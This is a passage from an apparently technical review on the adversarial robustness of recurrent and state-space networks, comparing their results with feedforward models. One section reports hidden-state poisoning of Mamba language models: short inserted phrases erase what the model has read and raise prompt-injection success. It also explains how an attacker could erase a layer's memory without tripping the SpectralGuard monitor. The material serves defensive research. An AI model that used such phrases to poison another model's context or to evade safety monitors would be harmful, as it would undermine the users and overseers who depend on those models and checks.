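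During forecasting, the relevant matrix is Ā + B̄K̄, which includes the feedback. If its spectral radius exceeds 1, the closed-loop system is unstable and the bound can grow exponentially with h. Checking only the decoder's own matrix, Ā, can miss this instability. If Ā = 0.5 and B̄K̄ = 0.6, for example, the decoder is stable by itself, but feedback raises the factor to 1.1, so an error in the decoder's state is 2.9 times as large by the twelfth forecast.

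Another version of the bound includes a factor of √n, where n is the number of state values in the decoder. Going from two to six state values raises that factor by 73%, but in a test on a noisy sine wave, the error under attack rose only from 4.04 to 4.11. In the same set of tests, the error grew with both ℓ and h. When Anand and Pappas varied ℓ, the encoder's spectral radius was between 0.87 and 0.93, so an unstable encoder cannot explain why the error grew with window length.

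They also designed an attack that needs neither gradients nor access to the model. A detector raises an alarm when the forecast error exceeds a threshold, so the attacker multiplies the whole input by a constant that should keep the error just below it. This works because the forecaster is nearly linear, so scaling its input scales the forecast by about the same factor. The formula for the constant uses the true future values, which an attacker on a live system would have to estimate.

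On US daily births data, the scaling attack raised the average error to 922, while PGD with a small step size left it at 380, almost the same as without an attack. On San Francisco traffic data, the error was 0.26 under the scaling attack and 0.07 under PGD. PGD had full access to the model and could in principle have found the same perturbation, so it failed because its step size was badly chosen. A test using only that attack would have made the forecaster look nearly immune on the births data.

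### Erasing a language model's memory

Language models often read documents written by someone else, so an attacker may be able to insert text between the information a model needs and the question it has to answer. In *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models*, Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026) tested whether a short phrase inserted there can make a model lose what it read earlier.

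The mechanism is the same as in the step-length example. If each token in a phrase multiplies the old state by at most 0.3, less than 0.1% of that state remains after six tokens, and the new state comes almost entirely from the phrase. Le Mercier and colleagues found six-token sequences that left the state of Mamba's first layer nearly the same whether or not the model had read a document beforehand.

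To measure the effect on recall, they gave each model the summary of a research paper, an inserted phrase, six unrelated summaries, and then true-or-false questions about the first summary. A score of 0 corresponds to guessing and 1 to perfect recall. The phrases in this test were ordinary text, written without access to the model.

| Model | Type | Score without phrase | Average score with phrase |
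| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mamba, 2.8 billion parameters | State space | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | Transformer | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| SmolLM3, 3 billion | Transformer | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Jamba, 52 billion | Hybrid | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Mamba lost 62% of its score on average. The drop in correct answers was smaller, because Mamba started at only about 62% correct and guessing gives 50%. Five of the seven phrases reduced its accuracy by 5 to 8 percentage points, and the other two had no statistically significant effect. Pythia was close to guessing from the start, so its slight improvement means little.

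SmolLM3 is a better comparison because it started with a perfect score and kept it. However, SmolLM3 was trained to follow instructions and Mamba was not. Le Mercier and colleagues know of no openly available Mamba of similar size with such training, so the comparison cannot fully separate the effect of the design from that of the training. They have evidence that Mamba was not just following an instruction to forget. In a larger set of phrases, one with harmless content lowered its score by 5.4 points, compared with 7.5 for a matching phrase about deletion.

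First-layer erasure also does not fully explain the loss of recall. The sequences that erased the first layer's state most completely often harmed recall less than the ordinary phrases did. Across the phrases, the loss of recall was much more closely related to the size of the activity in Mamba's middle layers than to first-layer erasure.

Jamba, in which seven of every eight layers are Mamba layers, was almost unaffected in the recall test, probably because its attention layers can access the original text directly. It did worse in a test of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides text in a document to make the model carry out a different task. Adding similar phrases before the injected task raised the attack's success rate from 49% to 74%. The rate rose from 40% to 51% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama transformer and fell from 27% to 17% for a 70-billion-parameter one. Since the rate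 changed in opposite directions for the two transformers, the larger rise for Jamba may partly reflect differences in training.

The original phrases had mixed effects on Mamba-2, a later version, and some improved its low score. A targeted search then found other phrases that reduced the score to zero.

In *SpectralGuard*, Bonetto (2026) proposes detecting such attacks by monitoring the decay factors in every layer and raising an alarm when the largest one stays low. The monitor's F1 score, which reflects both missed attacks and false alarms, was 0.96 out of 1 against attackers who ignored it and 0.84 against those who adapted to it. These are early results from a single independent researcher. The paper's theory gives an upper limit on memory of about 1.17 million tokens for a model whose observed memory was 1,000 tokens or fewer, so it is of little use for predicting how much a model will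 remember in practice.

Monitoring a layer's largest decay factor has a weakness too. A layer with decay factors of 0.99, 0.1 and 0.1 has the same largest factor as one with three factors of 0.99, but it loses most of its state almost at once. An attacker could therefore erase much of a layer's memory without lowering the monitored value. Normal text can also require large steps, for example when a new topic makes the old one irrelevant.

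### An attack on a financial model

*Mechanistic Interpretability of Mamba's Selective Gate in Financial Markets* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) compared a six-layer Mamba with a four-layer transformer when their inputs were perturbed directly. Both models read 60 days of data on large American companies and predicted each stock's return over the next five days. The table gives their mean squared error under random noise and the fast gradient sign method, the one-step attack described earlier.

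| Perturbation | Mamba | Transformer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.00184 | 0.00183 |
| Random noise, standard deviation 0.1 | 0.00366 | Between 0.00183 and 0.00187 |
| Gradient attack, size 0.1 | 0.03138 | 0.00341 |
| Random noise, standard deviation 0.5 | 0.03253 | 0.00187 |

The gradient attack multiplied Mamba's error by 17 and the transformer's by less than 2. But Roy and colleagues decline to rank the two models, because neither could predict returns. Both did slightly worse than always guessing the average return, a guess that no attack on the input could change.

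## Comparisons of recurrent and feedforward models under attack

The Mamba and the transformer in the financial study differed in depth as well as design, so the comparison could not isolate the effect of recurrence. Most direct comparisons between recurrent and feedforward networks have similar problems.

### What a fair comparison needs

A feedforward network is hard to match to a recurrent one in both size and computation. A recurrent network that passes its state through one layer ten times has the weights of one layer but does the computation of ten. A one-layer feedforward network of the same size does only a tenth of that computation, and a network with ten separate layers needs ten times the weights to do the same amount. A careful study includes both feedforward networks, because any advantage over the smaller one alone could come from the recurrent network's depth.

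Both networks also need the same training data, loss and tuning effort. In *Predify*, Choksi, Mozafari and colleagues (2021) re-examined an earlier recurrent classifier by Wen and colleagues, which had reached over 70% accuracy on CIFAR-100, compared with about 60% for its feedforward counterpart. Small changes to the learning-rate schedule raised the feedforward network to 70%, and extra normalization layers raised it to an average of 72%, level with the recurrent network. These figures are for unperturbed images, but poor tuning can lower a baseline's accuracy under attack too.

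An attack on a recurrent network should follow the gradient through every pass to the output that decides the label, because an attack on the first pass alone targets a substitute network. Gradient masking is a risk, as it was for the equilibrium models, so the test should also include gradient-free attacks.

Even a comparison that meets all these conditions would not test the claim about stability, because feedforward networks also settle to a unique equilibrium, as shown earlier. None of the studies in this section runs the direct test, which is to train the same recurrent network with and without a stability constraint and then attack both versions.

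### The argument from human vision

Many researchers expect feedback to make networks more robust because people are hard to fool with adversarial images and the visual cortex has far more feedback connections than feedforward ones. The best-known experiment is in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, by Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018). They showed 38 people images for about 63 milliseconds each, followed by a rapid series of random patterns. The short exposure limits the brain's time for feedback, so its processing should more closely resemble a feedforward network's.

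Nobody can compute gradients through a brain, so Elsayed and colleagues attacked ten convolutional networks together and relied on the perturbations to transfer to humans. Each network had a first layer added to imitate the blur of human peripheral vision. The perturbations changed each color value by up to 32 out of 255, which is visible but doesn't normally change what the image shows.

In sessions with images of cats and dogs, 29 of 35 people were less accurate on the adversarial images than on the clean ones. Lower image quality could explain some of this drop, so the experiment also included images with the perturbation flipped upside down. Twenty-two of the 35 were less accurate on the adversarial images than on the images with flipped perturbations. In another test, neither of the two answers was correct, and people chose the one favored by the attacker more often than chance. This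 bias was significant in quick responses but not in slow ones.

People with unlimited time generally recognize these images correctly. Elsayed and colleagues conclude that feedback and lateral connections matter for human robustness, but they give two possible explanations. Feedback may make human vision more robust to every attack, or people may remain vulnerable to attacks that nobody can yet construct, because perturbations designed for feedforward networks don't transfer to a brain with time to use its feedback. In the second case, the result would not show that human vision resists attacks designed for it. Longer viewing also allows eye movements, which bring in new information. The experiment did not measure whether neural activity converged, so even the first explanation would support a role for feedback without showing that stability matters.

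### How feedback could remove a perturbation

Predictive coding is a theory in which higher areas of the brain predict the activity of lower ones and use the prediction errors to correct themselves. An image classifier based on this theory makes its first pass as usual. A second set of layers then uses the activity of each layer to estimate the activity of the layer below it. The next pass mixes these estimates with the signal from the image. If the higher layers have recognized a cat in a noisy photograph, the estimates should resemble the features of a cat in a clean one, and mixing them in should remove some of the noise.

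A single unit shows how much this can achieve. Let its state be

e_{t+1} = βu + λd_t + (1 − β − λ)e_t

where u is the signal from the image, d_t is the feedback estimate, and β and λ now stand for the weights of these two terms. Suppose a perturbation raises u by δ, and the estimate d changes by a fraction r of the change in e. When the state has settled, it has moved by

βδ / (β + λ(1 − r))

With β = 0.8 and λ = 0.1, the first settings Choksi and colleagues used, the state moves by 0.89δ if the feedback does not change with the perturbation (r = 0), by 0.94δ if it changes half as much as the perturbation (r = 0.5), by δ if it changes equally (r = 1), and by 1.14δ if it changes twice as much (r = 2).

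In all these cases, each pass shrinks the gap between two states on the same image to between 0.1 and 0.3 of its size, so the unit contracts strongly whether or not the feedback helps. Whether it helps depends on how far the feedback follows the perturbation. Random noise may leave the higher layers' outputs mostly correct, which keeps r small. An attacker aims to make those outputs wrong, so feedback should help less against attacks than against noise.

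### Predictive coding in image classifiers

Choksi and colleagues added such feedback to two networks, VGG16 and EfficientNetB0, already trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They left the forward weights unchanged and trained the feedback layers only to reconstruct the activity below them. A further term in the update adjusts each layer's activity to make its reconstruction of the layer below more accurate. Before the first update, the network gives the same answers as the original, so comparing its answers before and after the updates holds the forward weights and their training constant, though not the amount of computation.

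| Accuracy under random noise | VGG16, before | VGG16, after 15 updates | EfficientNetB0, before | EfficientNetB0, after 15 updates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No noise | 71.6% | 71.5% | 77.3% | 75.4% |
| Standard deviation 0.5 | 35.6% | 38.6% | 57.7% | 56.2% |
| Standard deviation 0.75 | 16.7% | 18.5% | 37.1% | 41.1% |
| Standard deviation 1 | 5.6% | 7.1% | 17.0% | 23.6% |

The feedback helped under heavy noise, but it made EfficientNetB0 slightly worse under moderate noise and on clean images. On a benchmark with 19 kinds of corruption, the initial feedback settings reduced errors from several kinds of noise but not the average error. The average error fell only after Choksi and colleagues tuned the feedback strength on noisy images, which gave the recurrent version information about noise that the original network had not received.

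They also compared the internal activity for clean and noisy versions of the same image. In every layer, the two moved closer together with each update, which is direct evidence that the dynamics remove some of the effect of noise. But they did not report whether the activity for images of different classes also moved closer together, which could cancel the benefit.

The attacker had to make the network give a particular wrong label. Two attacks were variants of PGD, and the third, HopSkipJump, uses only the predicted labels. On average, fewer attacks succeeded after more updates, though the trend sometimes reversed. The effect was small, since the attacker needed only a slightly larger perturbation. The HopSkipJump results suggest that gradient masking does not fully explain the effect, but they cover only 100 images and one of the networks. Choksi and colleagues say that both networks remain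 far behind the best defenses, perhaps because neither was trained adversarially.

In *On the role of feedback in visual processing*, Alamia, Choksi and colleagues (2021), from the same team, varied the strength of the feedback directly. They attacked a small network with three convolutional layers that classifies CIFAR-10 photographs. They ran every version for ten steps, including one with the feedback switched off, so that all had the same depth. Versions with strong feedback typically took a larger perturbation to fool. The error-correction term gave no protection by itself, and adding it to the feedback slightly reduced robustness. Alamia and colleagues suggest that this term emphasizes the perturbation because the feedback never learned to reproduce perturbations.

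This comparison controls for depth and forward weights, so it is good evidence that feedback improves robustness. It is also evidence against stability as the explanation. With feedback and memory switched off, each layer depends only on the current input and not on its previous state, so the contraction factor is 0, the lowest possible. Yet this version was less robust than the versions with strong feedback.

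The noise experiments in the same study are less fair. The networks with feedback were more accurate than four feedforward networks under every kind and level of noise, even though three of the four had larger kernels, more features or more layers. But Alamia and colleagues tuned the feedback settings separately for each kind and level of noise, while the feedforward networks trained only on clean images. Choksi and colleagues later reported that separate tuning also worked for ResNets, but they struggled to find one setting that suited every kind of noise.

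### CNN-F

A related design has the most favorable result under strong attack. Huang, Gornet and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Networks with Recurrent Generative Feedback*, a different group from SONet's, call it CNN-F. Its first layers turn the image into features h, and the remaining layers predict the label. Feedback layers then generate a second set of features, g, from the class scores and a record of which units were active. The network moves its features toward the generated ones,

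h ← h + η(g − h)

and predicts the label again. The aim is to make the features, the active units and the label consistent with one another.

CNN-F doesn't read the image again after the first pass, so it belongs to the starting-state case. On CIFAR-10, it used two iterations with η = 0.1, which leaves 81% of the weight on the original features. The feedback can therefore replace only a small part of what an attacker has changed.

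Huang and colleagues adversarially trained both CNN-F and an ordinary convolutional network (CNN). The attacker could change each color value by up to 8/255. SPSA in the table is the gradient-free attack that revealed SONet's vulnerability.

| Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Clean | PGD, first pass | PGD, all passes | SPSA, first pass | SPSA, all passes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CNN | 79.1% | 42.3% | 42.3% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
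| CNN-F, last pass | 78.7% | 48.9% | 49.4% | 68.8% | 51.5% |
| CNN-F, average of passes | 80.3% | 48.7% | 55.0% | 71.6% | 58.8% |

CNN-F's worst result is 48.9%, compared with 42.3% for the other network. Its lead is smaller on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, where its best version scores 79.6% and the other network scores 77.1%.

The CIFAR-10 lead probably overstates the difference. An attack through all the passes targets the output that CNN-F uses, so it should do more damage than an attack on the first pass, but with PGD it did slightly less. Huang and colleagues explain that the attacker has to approximate the gradients of CNN-F's activation functions and work through a much deeper unrolled network. SPSA, which doesn't need those gradients, did far more damage when aimed at all the passes, leaving accuracy at 51.5%, compared with 68.8% when aimed at the first pass. On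 the ordinary CNN, PGD brought accuracy 24 points lower than SPSA did, but on the full CNN-F only 2 points lower. PGD through all the passes therefore seems to have missed many damaging perturbations, and a better attack might remove some or all of CNN-F's lead.

The training also differed, because CNN-F's loss included an extra term that pulled the features generated for an adversarial image toward those of the clean image. This term could make a network more robust even without feedback at test time.

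Without adversarial training, CNN-F corrected more of its mistakes on Fashion-MNIST as the number of passes grew, especially for large perturbations. But the attack targeted the first pass. Later passes compute a different function of the image, so they would probably correct some mistakes even if a direct attack on the last pass could succeed just as easily.

### Feedback in training and feedback at test time

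The benefit of feedback may arise during training rather than during the passes that follow. To separate these effects, Yan, Xiao and colleagues (2019; not the group behind TisODE), in *Recurrent Feedback Improves Feedforward Representations in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a network with feedback and then tested it with and without the feedback. They added three feedback loops to VGG16 and lateral connections within layers. With all of these connections switched off, the network has the same structure and number of weights as the original VGG16.

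| Accuracy | Clean ImageNet | Heavy random noise | One-step gradient attack | Partly hidden vehicles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGG16 | 71.1% | 13.0% | 42.5% | 34.5% |
| Trained with feedback, tested without | 71.6% | 18.0% | 47.2% | 50.0% |
| Trained and tested with feedback | 71.7% | 18.2% | 47.9% | 50.7% |

About 87% of the gain under attack remained after the feedback was switched off. A stable trajectory cannot explain that part, because without feedback the network makes only one pass and has no trajectory. Yan and colleagues found that training with feedback made the forward layers better at encoding noisy image patches the same way as clean ones. The extra fine-tuning may also have contributed, since the comparison network was the standard VGG16.

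The variant without lateral connections behaved differently. Its accuracy under heavy noise was 11.3% after a single pass, below VGG16's 13.0%, and rose to 16.1% after four rounds of feedback. Its advantage over VGG16 therefore came from the feedback passes, although a network trained to rely on feedback may do badly when it is missing.

The attack was weak. At the 30% level, VGG16 had 42.5% accuracy under the attack and 39.0% under random noise. The attack and noise scales may not be exactly comparable, but a gradient attack should do far more damage than random noise of similar size.

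In *Deep Feedback Models*, Calhas and Oliveira (2025) present a more recent design that is explicitly meant to be stable. It feeds a network's high-level output back to its input along with the image. It multiplies the update at step t by e^(−t), so the first update has full weight and the next four have about 37%, 14%, 5% and 2%. The state settles because the updates shrink on this fixed schedule, even if nearby trajectories have not converged. If a difference between two states can produce a difference twice as large in their unweighted updates, the gap between two runs can still grow about 7.5-fold over five steps.

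A feedback model was more accurate than a feedforward ResNet-18 at every noise level when both were trained and tested on ImageNet photographs with random noise. Without noise, the feedback model's accuracy was 41.8% and ResNet-18's was 36.3%. At the highest noise level, the accuracies were 27.8% and 26.0%. The feedback model lost 14 points and ResNet-18 lost 10, so the feedback model's advantage did not come from lower sensitivity to noise.

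A second experiment used retinal images, and all models were trained on clean ones. The score in the table is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking, and the last column averages it over eight kinds of corruption. C-RBP is a recurrent network whose training constrains its Jacobian to keep the network stable.

| Model | Clean | Corrupted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | 0.707 | 0.683 |
| Deep Feedback Model | 0.722 | 0.697 |
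| The same model with its feedback set to zero | 0.725 | 0.688 |
| Deep equilibrium model | 0.693 | 0.687 |
| C-RBP | 0.694 | 0.694 |

The version with its feedback set to zero still made five passes and used as much computation, but it scored lower on corrupted images, which suggests that feedback contributed something beyond extra computation. Scores fell least under corruption for C-RBP and the deep equilibrium model, the two designs meant to settle to an equilibrium, as expected if stability improves robustness. But their scores on clean images had standard deviations of about 0.05 and 0.07 across five training runs, far larger than the differences being compared. C-RBP also had about 13 times as many parameters as the Deep Feedback Model.

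Calhas and Oliveira came close to the direct test of stability when they removed only the fading schedule. Accuracy on small ImageNet images fell from 42.5% to 40.1%. They did not repeat this comparison on corrupted images, and they did not use adversarial attacks in any experiment.

### Sequential attention

*Towards Robust Image Classification Using Sequential Attention Models* (Zoran, Chrzanowski and colleagues, 2019) presents a classifier that, like a person looking at a scene, takes a series of glances, each of which depends on what it has already seen. A ResNet-152 processes the image once and produces a grid of features. At each step, an LSTM sends queries to this grid. Each query gives every location a weight, and the weighted sum of the features returns to the LSTM, which uses it to form the next queries. The LSTM predicts the label after 2 to 16 steps.

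All the networks were trained adversarially on ImageNet. In the tests, the attacker could change each color value by up to 16/255 and had to make the network choose a randomly selected wrong class.

| Accuracy | Clean | PGD, 100 steps | PGD, 1,000 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-152 | 70.7% | 36.9% | 29.5% |
| 2 attention steps | 72.3% | 40.1% | 34.0% |
| 4 attention steps | 72.5% | 42.5% | 38.0% |
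| 8 attention steps | 72.1% | 42.6% | 38.5% |
| 16 attention steps | 72.5% | 44.2% | 38.7% |

Zoran and colleagues describe a "computational race" in which the defender answers a longer attack with more attention steps, but their results only partly support this. Two steps gave about half the total gain, even though the LSTM sends its first queries before it has received any information about the image, so there is hardly any sequence. Going from 4 to 16 steps added less than one point under the longest attack, and the share of attacks that produced the chosen wrong label rose slightly, from 47.5% to 48.2%.

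Part of the gain must therefore come from the attention mechanism or from changes to the ResNet. Zoran and colleagues enlarged the ResNet's final grid from 7 × 7 to 28 × 28 to give the LSTM more locations to choose from. The larger grid also adds computation and preserves finer detail. After stronger adversarial training, the 16-step model kept 46.1% accuracy under 1,000 steps of PGD, compared with 36.2% for a ResNet-152 and 43.4% for DENOISE, a feedforward network with layers that smooth its features. The lead over the best feedforward network was less than three points.

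The advantage was also small when any wrong label counted as a successful attack. After 200 steps of PGD with the same limit of 16/255, the attention model had 9.8% accuracy and the ResNet had 6.3%. SPSA was much less effective than PGD against all the models, so Zoran and colleagues found no sign of gradient masking, but they acknowledge that PGD may not be the best attack on a sequential model.

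Many of the successful attacks worked by drawing attention away from the main object. One shifted it to branches in the background that faintly resembled a dog. Contraction of the LSTM's state would not prevent this, because the misleading features stay in the image and re-enter the LSTM at every step.

### Policies with memory

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions, by trying to collect as much reward as possible. An attacker may alter what the agent observes, such as a robot's sensor readings, without altering the world. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) describes an attacker trained by reinforcement learning to reduce the agent's reward. Its attacks were significantly stronger than many earlier ones. Training the agent and the attacker in alternation made the agent more robust. The paper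 also reports that an LSTM policy, which can use past observations, can help.

Memory can help here even if stable dynamics provide no benefit. Once an attacker alters the observations, the agent can no longer see the true state of the world, so the best action generally depends on earlier observations as well as the latest one.

Suppose the true state is constant and each observation o_t has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. A policy that uses only the latest observation has a typical error of 0.1. A policy with memory can keep a running average, m_{t+1} = λm_t + (1 − λ)o_t, where λ is again the contraction factor.

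| Policy | Typical error from random noise | Error if an attacker adds 0.1 to every observation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Latest observation only | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Running average, λ = 0.5 | 0.058 | 0.1 |
| Running average, λ = 0.9 | 0.023 | 0.1 |

The average with the weaker contraction removes more noise because it combines more observations. Neither average helps against a constant shift. A feedforward policy that takes the last 19 observations as input and averages them has the same typical error, 0.023, as the running average with λ = 0.9, even though the feedforward policy has no recurrent state that could be stable or unstable.

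In control, the policy's actions also change what it observes next, so a stable network can be part of an unstable system. Consider a machine whose deviation s from its target grows by 10% per step unless a policy corrects it. If the policy subtracts 0.6 times the latest observation, the deviation halves at every step. If it instead subtracts 0.6 times a running average of earlier observations with λ = 0.9, the correction comes too late, and the machine swings around its target with deviations that grow by about 2.5% per step. The memory contracts with either λ = 0.9 or λ = 0.5, but only λ = 0.5 keeps the machine under control.

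The finding that an LSTM can help does not show whether memory or stability is responsible. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to compare three policies, each facing an attacker trained against it: an ordinary LSTM, a feedforward network that receives a window of recent observations, and a recurrent network whose state dynamics are constrained to contract.

### Text and speech

Text is streamed input, but its perturbations are unusual because an attacker replaces whole words. In the early attack by Papernot and colleagues, the LSTM read film reviews as sequences of word vectors, each with 128 numbers. To change a word, the attacker searched a 10,000-word dictionary for the replacement whose vector differed from the original's in the directions the gradients indicated. The algorithm repeated this until the LSTM's label for the review changed, and it did not require the new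 text to make sense.

Replacing a word may change the input by a large amount, so a certified radius for small perturbations is of little use if the distance between the two word vectors exceeds it. Contraction can still limit how far the effect of the changed word spreads.

This LSTM based its decision on the average of its states over the whole review, not on the last state. Suppose each replacement moves the state by at most s when the network reads the word, and later steps contract with factor λ. One replacement then contributes at most s/(1 − λ) to the sum of all the states, so k replacements in a review of n words shift the average by at most

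ks / ((1 − λ)n)

For 9 replacements in 71 words, roughly the averages in the experiment, this limit is 1.27s for λ = 0.9 and 0.25s for λ = 0.5. A network without recurrence that processes each word separately and averages the results corresponds to λ = 0, with a limit of 0.13s. Recurrence lets a changed word affect how the network processes the words after it, and contraction limits this effect. For the same s, even the strongest contraction can only lower the limit to that of the network without recurrence.

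Papernot and colleagues did not attack a feedforward model, so their experiment cannot show whether real LSTMs are more or less robust than feedforward models. Their LSTM had also overfitted, with 100% accuracy on its training reviews and 78% on new ones, and they attacked it using the training reviews. A comparison would need the same word vectors, training data and replacement rules for both models. To test whether stability affects robustness, it would also need LSTMs with different degrees of contraction but similar accuracy.

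The earlier bounds for small perturbations apply more directly to speech, because an attacker can change every audio sample slightly. A speech recognizer must also combine sounds across a word or phrase, so it has the same conflict between memory and robustness as the state space models.
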